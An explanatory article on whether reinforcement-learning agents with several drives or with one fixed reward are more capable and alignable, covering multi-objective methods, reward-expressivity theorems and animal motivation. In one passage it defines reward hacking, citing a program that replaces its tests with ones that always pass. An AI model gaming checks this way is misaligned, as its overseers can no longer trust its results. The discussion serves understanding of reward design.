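# Many Drives or One Fixed Objective: Which Makes Agents More Capable, Predictable and Alignable in Open Environments?

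## What is the difference between one fixed objective and many drives?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot and a language model that edits files. Engineers often train agents by reinforcement learning. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it accumulates more reward over time. In the standard version, one reward function stays the same throughout.

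Animals appear to have several motives. They eat when hungry, flee when frightened, and explore unfamiliar objects for no obvious gain. Some researchers have tried to build agents that likewise have several drives. A drive here is a source of motivation that has its own reward or target, and its pull can vary with the agent's state. A multi-drive agent's behaviour results from several drives that can conflict, while a single-objective agent is trained and makes its choices using one fixed numerical reward. The two designs may differ in how capable the agent is, how well people can predict it, and how easily they can align it, meaning get it to do what they want.

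### A robot with a battery

Take a field robot that collects rock samples. It has to recharge at a base station, and its motors fail if they get too hot. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, for instance "below a fifth of full charge, drive to the base". Suppose the engineers give it a reward of 1 for every sample and nothing for anything else. What training then maximises is the discounted return,

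$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future. The action value, or Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the return the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its policy from then on.

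When the battery has only enough charge for one more sample, taking it earns 1 and leaves the robot permanently without power, so that action has a value of 1. Recharging earns nothing for three steps and then, assuming for simplicity that the new charge lasts forever, one sample per step, for a value of $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. This value is 7.29 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so the robot drives to the charger, but only 0.25 when $\gamma = 0.5$, so it takes the sample and runs out of power.

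None of the rewards in this example includes the battery. The far-sighted robot recharges because it needs charge to collect samples, so an observer who sees it head for the charger cannot tell whether it has a drive to recharge or is only planning ahead to collect samples. To find out, the observer has to look at how the robot was built, and there are four places to look.

### Four places where objectives can be one or many

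The yardstick is the external measure someone uses to judge the agent. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues call it the fitness function, which takes an agent's whole history and returns one number. They then search for the reward function that produces the highest average fitness across a range of environments when an agent learns from it. In this set-up, the best reward function need not match the yardstick. A yardstick can also consist of several measures. The people running the robot's mission may care about samples, wear on the motors and the risk of losing the machine, and never convert these into a common unit.

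An agent learns from its reward, which is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking is when the agent scores well on the reward but fails at what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a program that earns points for passing tests and replaces the tests with ones that always pass.

The machinery that turns observations into an action can be a single network that outputs one value per action, or several components that each output their own values. An agent has only one body, so conflicts between its needs must be resolved before it moves. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) explain that the designer can resolve these conflicts early, by merging the needs into one reward, or late, when the agent selects its action.

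The motives are what the trained agent ends up pursuing, and they need not match the reward. *Reward Function Design* explains that in one common family of designs, an agent that plans ahead scores its plans with a learned estimate of value and never uses the reward function. Training moves the estimate towards the reward in familiar situations, but the two diverge in unfamiliar ones. If every good sample during training lay beside red rock, the robot's learned values might favour red rock, and nobody would notice until it reached a valley where the red rock was worthless.

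The number of objectives can differ between the process that shapes an agent and the agent itself, and evolution is the standard illustration. Natural selection favours reproductive success and, loosely speaking, nothing else. Yet Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to the claim that maximising one reward suffices for intelligence, point out that the animals it produced have hunger, thirst and social attachment, and need no internal representation of reproduction as a goal. Fear and curiosity are further examples of such drives. The analogy with artificial agents is loose, since no engineer chose what natural selection favours. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have led them to have preferences of their own.

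Simulations can reproduce the gap between what evolution selects for and what agents pursue. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), each agent inherits a reward function from its parent, spends its life learning to maximise it, and passes mutated copies to its children. Agents die of hunger or old age. The rewards depend on food and movement. Reproduction is not rewarded, but it affects which reward functions survive.

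The claim that "agents with many drives do better" is incomplete unless it says whether the drives are separate evaluation measures, training rewards or components inside the agent. An engineer can train an agent on four rewards but evaluate it with one measure, or train it on one reward but divide its internals into separate modules.

### Three ways to build in several drives

The simplest design is a weighted sum. The engineers write one reward for samples, one for charge and one for temperature, multiply each by a weight, and add them:

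$$r = w_1 r_{\text{samples}} + w_2 r_{\text{charge}} + w_3 r_{\text{cool}}$$

Turning several rewards into one number this way is called scalarisation. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the result is equivalent to an ordinary problem with one reward, so it is easy to implement with any standard algorithm. Choosing the weights is harder. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual workflow as semi-blind: engineers guess some weights, train the agent, look at what it does, and adjust. Doubling the weight on samples generally won't double the number of samples, because the weights affect outcomes through everything the agent learns. Once the rewards are summed, the agent is single-objective in its training and its machinery, whatever the engineers intended by the three terms.

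A second design keeps the rewards apart as a vector, a list with one entry per objective, and accumulates a separate return for each. Two policies may then have no natural order. Collecting ten samples with an average charge of 60% is neither better nor worse than collecting eight with 80%, although both beat collecting seven with 60%. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse. To choose among these outcomes, the designers supply a utility function, which maps the list of returns to a single score. This function may be non-linear, such as one that returns the lower of the two totals so that extra samples cannot make up for a neglected battery.

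*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* stresses that such a rule has to apply to the accumulated returns. Suppose that, over two steps, one policy does all its sampling first and its upkeep second, earning (2, 0) and then (0, 2). Another does a little of both each time, earning (0.5, 0.5) twice. The totals are (2, 2) and (1, 1), so the "lower of the two" rule scores the policies 2 and 1. If the engineers instead apply the rule at every step and add up the results, the scores are 0 and 1, and the worse policy wins. A weighted sum gives the same scores whether it is applied at each step or to the totals. The vector design also lets the system learn a whole set of policies in advance and switch between them when people's priorities change.

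The third design gives each drive its own learner. Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), have every subagent compute action values from its own reward and pass them to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. Arbitration is the general name for any procedure that turns the conflicting preferences of several drives into one action. For the field robot, on a hot afternoon with a low battery, the numbers might look like this:

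| Action | Sampling learner | Charging learner | Cooling learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the sample | 6 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Drive to the charger | 1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Park in the shade | 0 | −1 | 4 | 3 |

Giving each drive its own learner and adding their action values to choose an action can be equivalent to maximizing a single weighted sum of rewards. For any given policy, the separate action values add up to the action value of the summed reward, as long as all the learners use the same discount factor. A robot with one learner and a robot with three can therefore have the same objective and differ only in how they learn to achieve it. This equivalence breaks if the arbitrator does something other than add the values, such as letting the most urgent drive take over.

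### What "messy" adds

When several drives have fixed weights, a unit of charge always trades for the same amount of sampling. People who call animal motivation messy mean that the strength of each drive depends on the animal's internal state, with no fixed exchange rate between drives. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal. Vamplew and colleagues allow that the brain may have something like a common currency for value, but add that the rate at which it converts into particular drives changes with context.

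Engineers can build this kind of dependence out of homeostasis, which means keeping an internal quantity near a target level, the set-point. Dulberg and colleagues use a formula of this type. Each internal level $h_i$ has a set-point $h_i^*$, and the total drive is

$$D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^4}$$

The reward at each step is the amount by which $D$ falls. Suppose the robot's charge is four units from its set-point and its temperature is one unit from its own. Restoring one unit of charge then gives a reward of about 6.98, and restoring one unit of temperature gives about 0.03, a ratio of more than 200 to one. If both are four units off, restoring one unit of either gives about 4.27. The exchange rate between charge and temperature changes greatly, but the reward is still a single number that one learner can maximise. A shifting exchange rate is therefore, on its own, weak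 evidence that an agent has more than one objective.

In a stronger sense of "messy", the priorities themselves change with experience and no formula fixes them ahead of time. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (2006) partly fits this description. Its framework represents a robot's possibly conflicting goals as a set of drives, keeps their levels comparable, and lets their priorities adapt during the robot's lifetime. Curiosity also complicates the simple picture of drives, because it has no level to measure and no obvious set-point. Designers usually supply it as an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself. Belikov requires the agent to compute this reward only from what it observes during its own lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment.

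### Open environments

The case for drives is mostly about open environments, which change, are never fully visible to the agent, and pose tasks nobody has listed in advance. In the board game Go, by contrast, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and the only task is to win. Vamplew and colleagues therefore use Go as their example of a problem that may have only a single, clearly defined objective.

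Researchers who want something more open often turn to survival and dungeon games. In Crafter, every game has a new map, and the player sees only the land nearby. It has to eat, drink and sleep while it gathers materials, makes tools and fights off monsters. NetHack sends the player down through randomly generated dungeon levels full of items whose effects the player must discover. Craftax combines elements of both, and Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, describe it as "a larger-scale open-ended RL environment". These games are only partly open, because their programmers wrote all the rules, and Craftax rewards only items on a finite list of achievements. Craftax also gives that reward as a single number, so even here the openness of the environment doesn't determine how many objectives the agent should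 have.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of the two designs needs to hold several things equal. The robots need to be scored on the same measure, because scores based on each robot's own reward are in different units and can't be compared. They also need equal experience, since a robot that has practised for a million steps will usually beat one that has practised for a thousand. Computing power needs to be equal too, including both the size of the networks and the effort put into tuning them. Equal information is the easiest condition to miss. A robot with a charging drive needs a battery gauge, and if its single-objective rival has no gauge, the comparison may measure the value of the gauge rather than the difference between the designs.

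Dulberg and colleagues come close to meeting all of this. They compared an agent with one learner to an agent with four separate learners in a simple grid world with four resources. Both agents saw the same three-by-three patch of the grid and all four internal levels. Both had about 1.09 million trainable parameters and trained for 30,000 steps with the same learning rate and discount factor, which the researchers had picked because it suited the single learner. They scored both agents by the average distance of the internal levels from their set-points over the second half of training.

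The one remaining difference is how the rewards are calculated. The single learner's reward applies the formula for $D$ above to all four levels together. Each separate learner applies it only to its own level, where it reduces to the squared distance from the set-point. The four separate rewards do not add up to the combined one. For a robot four units short of charge and one unit too warm, fixing the temperature earns 1 under the separate scheme and 0.03 under the combined scheme, while a unit of charge earns roughly 7 under both. The combined scheme gives almost no reward for meeting a small need while a large one is unmet, so a performance gap between the two agents could come from this difference in rewards as well as from separating the learners.

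## Can a single number express everything that several drives can?

If a single reward could represent any goal that a set of drives can, a designer would lose nothing in principle by using it, and the two designs would differ only in how easily agents learn. Otherwise, a single-objective agent would be unable to pursue some of those goals, however well it learned.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that every ability people associate with intelligence serves to maximise one numerical reward. They argue that a single aim in a complicated world can require many abilities. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. They also point to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had set separate objectives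 for openings, tactics and endgames, then struggled to combine them. Silver and colleagues do not claim that learning from a single reward will be fast, and they present the step from board games to the natural world as a conjecture.

They say little about multiple objectives, but they write that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time and risk aversion. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case of the general problem, and expect a solution to that problem to cover it.

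Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, that a list of rewards is the general case, because a single reward is a list with one entry. A method that handles lists of any length therefore also handles a single reward, while a method built for a single reward may fail on a longer list. Which side is right depends on whether every problem with a list of rewards can be converted into a problem with one.

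The dispute also mixes up two hypotheses. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish this from their own hypothesis, which is only that some rewards would produce intelligence in a rich enough world. They suggest that even a reward for collecting round pebbles might do so. A goal that no reward can express would therefore refute Sutton's hypothesis but not theirs. Vamplew and colleagues accept that one reward could produce knowledge, imitation and basic language, but doubt that it accounts for the full complexity of human language and social life, or for the ability to take on new tasks. Their worries about safety and about explaining an agent's decisions are separate from the question of what a number can express.

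### Adapting when goals change

The most practical argument in the reply is about new tasks. Suppose the field robot has learned three policies and separately recorded what each returns in samples and in charge: (10, 2), (6, 6) and (1, 9). With weights of 0.8 on samples and 0.2 on charge, the policies score 8.4, 6 and 2.6, so the robot uses the first. A dust storm then cuts the solar power at the base, and the engineers swap the weights. The scores become 3.6, 6 and 7.4, and the robot can switch to the third policy without any new experience. A robot that had recorded only the combined 8.4 could not work out how much of it came from samples, so it would have to learn again under the new weights.

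Researchers call this multi-policy learning. Its advantage comes from information as much as from having several objectives. Engineers could include the current weights in what a single-reward agent observes and vary them during training so that it learns to respond to them. The list of rewards also helps only when priorities shift among objectives already on it, and open environments will produce both these shifts and new objectives. If the operators start to care about soil contamination, and nobody has been measuring it, both robots have to start over.

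Vamplew and colleagues consider another defence of a single reward, that an agent given one external reward might develop internal rewards of its own, as animals did through evolution. They object that the agent would have to modify its own structure to do this, and that designers would do better to build in the separate rewards. This is a judgement about engineering, so it doesn't settle what one reward could achieve in principle.

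### What a weighted sum misses

Now suppose the robot has three policies, which return (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in samples and upkeep over a whole mission. If samples have weight $w$ and upkeep has weight $1-w$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, the policies score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so the third policy never has the highest weighted sum. Under the "lower of the two" rule, which counts only the worse-served objective, the policies score 0, 0 and 4, so the third is best.

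The third policy is on the Pareto front, since neither of the others beats it on both counts. But on a graph it lies below the straight line joining the other two, in what Vamplew and colleagues describe as a concave region of the front, so no linear weighting gives it the highest score. If it had returned (6, 6), it would have been above the line and scored highest for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

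However, the robot could flip a coin before each mission and follow the first policy on heads and the second on tails. Its average return would be (5, 5), which is higher than the third policy's (4, 4) on both objectives. Operators who run hundreds of missions and care only about the totals should prefer the coin flip. The third policy is better only if each mission has to be balanced, for instance because a robot that neglects its upkeep for a whole mission doesn't come back.

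Published formulas differ on whether to combine the objectives before or after averaging over runs. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024), a study of small language models, applies the combining rule to each run's totals and then averages the results. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) averages each objective over runs first and then applies the rule. Under the second formula, the worse-served rule scores the coin-flip at 5, which beats (4, 4), and scores each of the two options it chooses between at 0. A weighted sum still can't reproduce this ranking, because it always scores a coin-flip at the average of the two options' scores and so can never rank the flip above both.

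Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. They define a task as a ranking of all possible policies. They show that if no weighted sum of the original rewards reproduces the ranking that a multi-objective rule gives, no other Markov reward does either.

The proof relies on how returns are calculated under a Markov reward. A policy's expected return is the reward for each combination of situation and action, multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy leads there, and added up. Each separate objective's return has the same form, so if the single return depends only on the objectives' returns, it must be a weighted sum of them.

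Many rules that designers might want are not linear. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards cannot express strict priority, where upkeep comes first and samples only break ties. These rewards also cannot express the worse-served rule, a count of how many objectives reach a threshold, or the instruction to maximise samples once charge has reached some minimum. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a minimum that every policy already meets.

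People averse to risk may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. In a related theorem, Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can express any of the standard risk-averse utilities of an existing reward's return. *Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, had listed risk-aversion among the things one reward can represent. The two claims are compatible because that paper's reward comes from an environment whose output may depend on the whole history.

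Requiring a reward to rank every policy correctly is demanding. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank best, some Markov reward will always achieve that, as long as the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current situation. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones that training might produce. This is a good reason to rank more than the best policy correctly, but a weaker reason to require the right order for every pair, since misordering two very bad policies does little harm.

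### Drives that look different distances ahead

Everything so far assumes that the objectives share a discount factor, but drives may well have different ones. Vamplew and colleagues note that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem this can cause with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent calculates the value of the work and the play in each plan separately, then adds the two.

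| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. From today's perspective, a second day of play would add 0.25 but lose 0.27 by delaying work, so working is better. The next day, that same day of play adds the full 0.5 and delaying work loses 0.30, so the agent plays again. It makes the same calculation every day and ends up playing forever, which it ranks as the worst of the four plans.

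Pitis then asks whether some better way of combining the objectives would avoid this, and sets four requirements:

- The combined preferences, like the separate ones, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. The agent can rank any two options consistently. Mixing both options with the same third one doesn't reverse their order, and any option ranked between two others falls between some mixtures of those two.
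- Preferences are dynamically consistent: what the agent wants today for tomorrow is what it will want tomorrow.
- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combination.
- The method works for any set of objectives that are rational in this sense, and every objective has some influence on the result.

The theorem is that no method meets all four, provided there are at least three policies of which none is a mixture of the other two. By a result that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, the first and third requirements make the combined value a weighted sum of the separate values, apart from a constant, with the same weights in every situation. Dynamic consistency means that each value equals the reward now plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. Take two plans that start with the same action and then diverge. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the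 differences that the divergence makes to the two objectives, and let $\gamma_\Sigma$ be the combined agent's discount factor. Working out the gap between the plans in two ways gives

$$\gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2) = \gamma_1 w_1\Delta_1 + \gamma_2 w_2\Delta_2$$

If the divergence matters only to the first objective, $\Delta_2$ is zero and $\gamma_\Sigma$ must equal $\gamma_1$. If it matters only to the second, $\gamma_\Sigma$ must equal $\gamma_2$. Both can hold only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$, in which case Pitis confirms that an ordinary weighted sum works.

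The agent can avoid this problem if its weights depend on the past. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. A second day of play would now gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from play and lose 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 from work, the same values as the day before, so the agent goes to work. It only has to remember one extra number per objective, not its whole history. Once the engineers add those numbers to the description of the situation, a single Markov reward is enough again.

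This solution ties the agent to its first-day priorities. After ten steps, play has less than 0.3% of the weight of work. Pitis therefore suggests letting the remembered weights fade towards the agent's current preferences. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. With full memory, it still plays once and then works forever, a plan worth 3.200 when valued on the first day. With a memory factor of 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105.

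The procrastinator has two drives, each sensible by itself, but fails because it adds their values without keeping track of the past. So it would be odd to take all this as an argument for drives. An engineer who gives a robot separate learners with different discount factors should expect the same problem.

### When one number is enough

Even for a single task, a reward may be unable to specify the right behavior if the robot doesn't remember what it has done. Suppose the robot visits two sites and should use the drill at one and the hammer at the other, in either order. A Markov reward assigns a value to each tool at each site. The two correct plans, drill–hammer and hammer–drill, together collect the same four values as drill–drill and hammer–hammer. So if the correct plans tie for the best score, the wrong ones must tie with them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and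 colleagues, 2021) gives an abstract version of this case, along with the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If the robot remembers which tool it used first, a reward can score both correct plans above the wrong ones.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in tiny environments, most with four situations and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no Markov reward that made all the acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse. The share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and report when none exists.

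Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals one number can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done, and between lotteries over histories. If the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the designer can define the reward for a new step $t$ as the amount by which it raises that utility:

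$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history with the new step added. One number is then always enough, although computing it may require remembering the whole history.

This construction makes the balanced policy optimal, which no weighted sum did. Suppose the utility is the lower of the robot's two running totals, and the robot is rewarded for each increase in that utility. Without discounting, the rewards over a mission total 0 for (10, 0), 0 for (0, 10) and 4 for (4, 4). A single-reward agent that remembers both totals will therefore choose the balanced policy, (4, 4).

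Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to guarantee a Markov reward. Under this axiom, putting the same experience before two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience. They prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if it can be expressed by a Markov reward with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, and they have formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean. The procrastinator breaks the fifth axiom because adding a day at the start halves the strength of its preferences about play but reduces the strength of its preferences about work by only a tenth.

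Some goals violate the earlier axioms, and memory can't fix that. Bowling and colleagues give an example with a constraint on averages, adapted here to the robot. The operators want as many samples as possible, provided the average charge margin isn't negative. Plan A yields 2 samples with a margin of 0. Plan B yields 10 samples with a margin of −1, which breaks the rule, so A is better. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out its chosen plan or plan C, which yields 2 samples with a margin of +1. The mixture of A and C averages 2 samples, the mixture of B and C averages 6, and both satisfy the rule, so B is now the better choice, even though both plans were mixed with the same third option. No reward can reproduce this reversal, even one that depends on the entire history, because the expected total reward of a lottery is always the average of the expected totals of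 its parts.

It is partly a matter of taste whether this counts against the single number or the goal. Limits on average emissions or average cost are ordinary goals. But someone who accepts the axioms as a definition of rationality will say that the operators should replace the hard limit with a value for each unit of charge.

Completeness requires that any two options can be ranked or declared equally good. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana meets this requirement, but someone who has no view on how to weigh justice against mercy doesn't. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can't encode goals that allow for incomparable or incommensurable values. The operators who never settled how many samples would justify losing the robot have incomplete preferences of this kind. A list of rewards can record their indecision, but it doesn't tell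 the robot what to do. If they add a rule that always picks an action, they have settled the trade-off by choosing that rule.

Open environments add another limit, because the reward that expresses a task can depend on the environment. For example, a robot might be instructed to remain able to return to its base, whether or not it ever does. On a known map, engineers can find every spot with no way back and penalise it. But Skalse and Abate prove that instructions of this type generally have no single Markov reward that works on all maps. Abel and colleagues similarly show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no reward that suits them all. Adding a second drive with the same kind of reward would not help, because its reward would also depend on the map.

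These theorems therefore apply to simple rewards that ignore history, and to a few rules that conflict with the usual axioms of rational choice. They do not show that an agent with several drives performs better. If such an agent picks its actions deterministically from the current situation, some single reward makes exactly that behaviour optimal, by Skalse and Abate's result. Finding that reward may be hard, and learning from it may be slow, but Abel and colleagues explicitly exclude learning from their analysis.

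Williams's experiment suggests that separate objectives can help in practice even when a single number could express the same goal. Williams trained one small model to judge each of twelve principles, such as factuality and conciseness, and combined their scores to train language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In a comparison of seven combining rules on one of the smallest models, GPT-2-medium, every rule beat training with a single overall judge, and the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise. The weighted sum did as well as the worst-case rule, and a weighted sum can always be rewritten as one reward, so the gain cannot have come from expressing a goal that one number could not. A likelier explanation is that judging one principle at a time is easier than judging everything at once. These models were weak even for 2024, and they were writing conversational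 replies, where neglecting an objective does not end the run as a flat battery would.

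## Do animals and people pursue one objective or many?

Animals and people cope with open environments, so supporters of multi-drive designs often point to them. Vamplew and colleagues argue that if separate rewards matter for intelligence, evolved brains should have them, and that brains do. But an animal can have many needs and still combine them into one number before it learns or acts.

### From one drive to several motives

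In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that hunger, thirst and other bodily needs all feed one general drive, and that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces it. The theory could not easily explain behaviour that meets no bodily need. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi et al., 2025) notes that rats would rather explore a complex maze than a simple one. In Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, infant monkeys clung to a cloth figure even when a wire one supplied their milk. Hull's followers could add a drive to explore and another for contact, but adding a drive for every new behaviour explains very little.

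Psychologists came to treat these motives as separate systems. Bodily needs such as hunger have set-points, but curiosity has none. Robert White argued in 1959 for a further motive, competence, the drive to deal effectively with one's surroundings. Social motives attach an animal to others, such as its parents or its young.

These motives can override one another. Gruaz and colleagues describe experiments in which people risked an electric shock to learn how a magic trick worked, and monkeys gave up juice for information about future rewards. Curiosity itself may be more than one motive. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, separate the wish to understand from the wish for variety, because mice seek out highly variable sights and sounds even when they have nothing left to learn from them.

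### Many needs, one reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave Hull's idea a mathematical form. Their total drive is a more general version of the one that Dulberg and colleagues used for their grid-world agents:

$$D = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

Dulberg and colleagues set $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. In both versions, the reward is the fall in $D$.

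Suppose an animal is three units short of food and one unit short of water. With those exponents, the animal gets a reward of 4.93 for eating a unit of food and 0.06 for drinking a unit of water, so the more urgent need dominates, as it did for the robot with the low battery.

Thirst also reduces the reward from food. The same unit of food would give a reward of 5.00 if the animal needed no water, 2.88 if it were three units short of water, and 0.89 if it were six units short. Keramati and Gutkin show that one need suppresses the others in this way whenever $n > m > 1$, and they compare this with findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. If both exponents were 1, the drive would be the sum of the deficits, and a unit of anything the animal lacked would always give a reward of 1.

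The same condition makes the animal averse to risk. If it needs only food and is three units short, one unit gives a reward of 5 and two units give a reward of 8. A coin flip between two units and nothing gives 4 on average, which is less than the 5 from one unit for certain. These patterns match much animal behaviour, but Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of exponents that produces them, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

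They also prove that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its body as close to the set-points as it can, as long as it discounts the future. In separate time steps, the argument takes one line:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The left side is the total discounted reward. The right side includes the starting drive $D_0$, which the animal cannot change, so it can raise the total only by lowering the discounted sum of its later drives. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last states count, so an animal that nearly starved and then recovered would get the same total as one that was never hungry.

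An experiment with water had contradicted Hull's original theory that a fall in bodily need is itself the reward. Experimenters trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for a drink, then disconnected it and offered a yellow one. The yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and the same amount straight to the stomach, through a tube, in the other. Only the first group learned to use the yellow key. Hull's theory predicts that both groups should have learned, because water satisfies thirst by either route.

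Keramati and Gutkin's solution is that the brain uses the taste and feel of food or drink in the mouth to estimate how much it will help, then calculates the reward from that estimate. This also explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. The reward is then a proxy for the need, and drinking saccharin is a natural case of reward hacking. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only if the estimates are right on average.

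In this theory, then, an animal regulates many needs but learns from a single number, like the robot with a homeostatic reward.

### Does the brain compare everything on one scale?

Someone choosing between an apple and an hour of rest might first convert both into a common unit of value, which neuroscientists call a common currency. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, combined many brain-imaging studies and concluded that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down at the front of the brain, is the main area that represents value on a common scale. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), activity in this area and the adjoining orbitofrontal cortex rises with the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and scenery, and part of it tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at an attractive face.

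Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reply that anything that influences choice, including attention and the preparation of a movement, will correlate with value. They also point out that many of these signals are relative. In an early study of single neurons, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. The activity of such a cell reflects the result of a comparison, so it cannot be the fixed value that the comparison started from.

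They propose a stricter test that, as far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried. If neurons encode value on a true scale, they should respond to two cues presented together, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, much as they respond to a different cue that promises 0.2 ml.

Hayden and Niv think that brains may often learn what to do without storing the value of each option. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that adjusts its action tendencies directly might end up always choosing the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets the most juice available, but nobody could tell from those tendencies that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

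One human experiment fits this account. People learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to choose the one that loses. They had apparently learned which option in each pair was better, not how much each was worth. But a brain that calculated values and rescaled them within each pair would make the same mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against a fixed scale than against the brain calculating values at all.

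*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making and intersystem competition* (Sripada, 2026) answers that an animal may use a common currency while learning even if it doesn't use one when choosing. The learner with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 had to adjust them using some measure of how good each outcome was, and that measure has to combine food, safety and everything else. Sripada makes a similar point about rules of thumb. A shopper who compares two flats on price, and looks at size only if the prices are close, doesn't need an overall value for either flat. But there is evidence that people learn which rule to use by weighing its accuracy against the time it takes, and Sripada counts this as a common currency for strategies.

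Much of the disagreement is about where a common currency would operate. Hayden and Niv accept that adding up future rewards of different types requires a common unit, while Sripada accepts that someone using a rule of thumb doesn't choose directly by value. Both positions are compatible with a brain that has a single training signal but no shared scale in the process that selects actions. But Sripada's broader definition makes the theory harder to refute, because a currency missing from one of choice, learning or strategy selection could still operate in another.

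Experiments that interfere with the brain have not settled the matter either. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex help cause decisions, whereas *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off the inner part of this region does not change choices. Both findings can be true if the relevant cells are elsewhere in the region, and *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) places them in its central part.

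### One dopamine signal or several?

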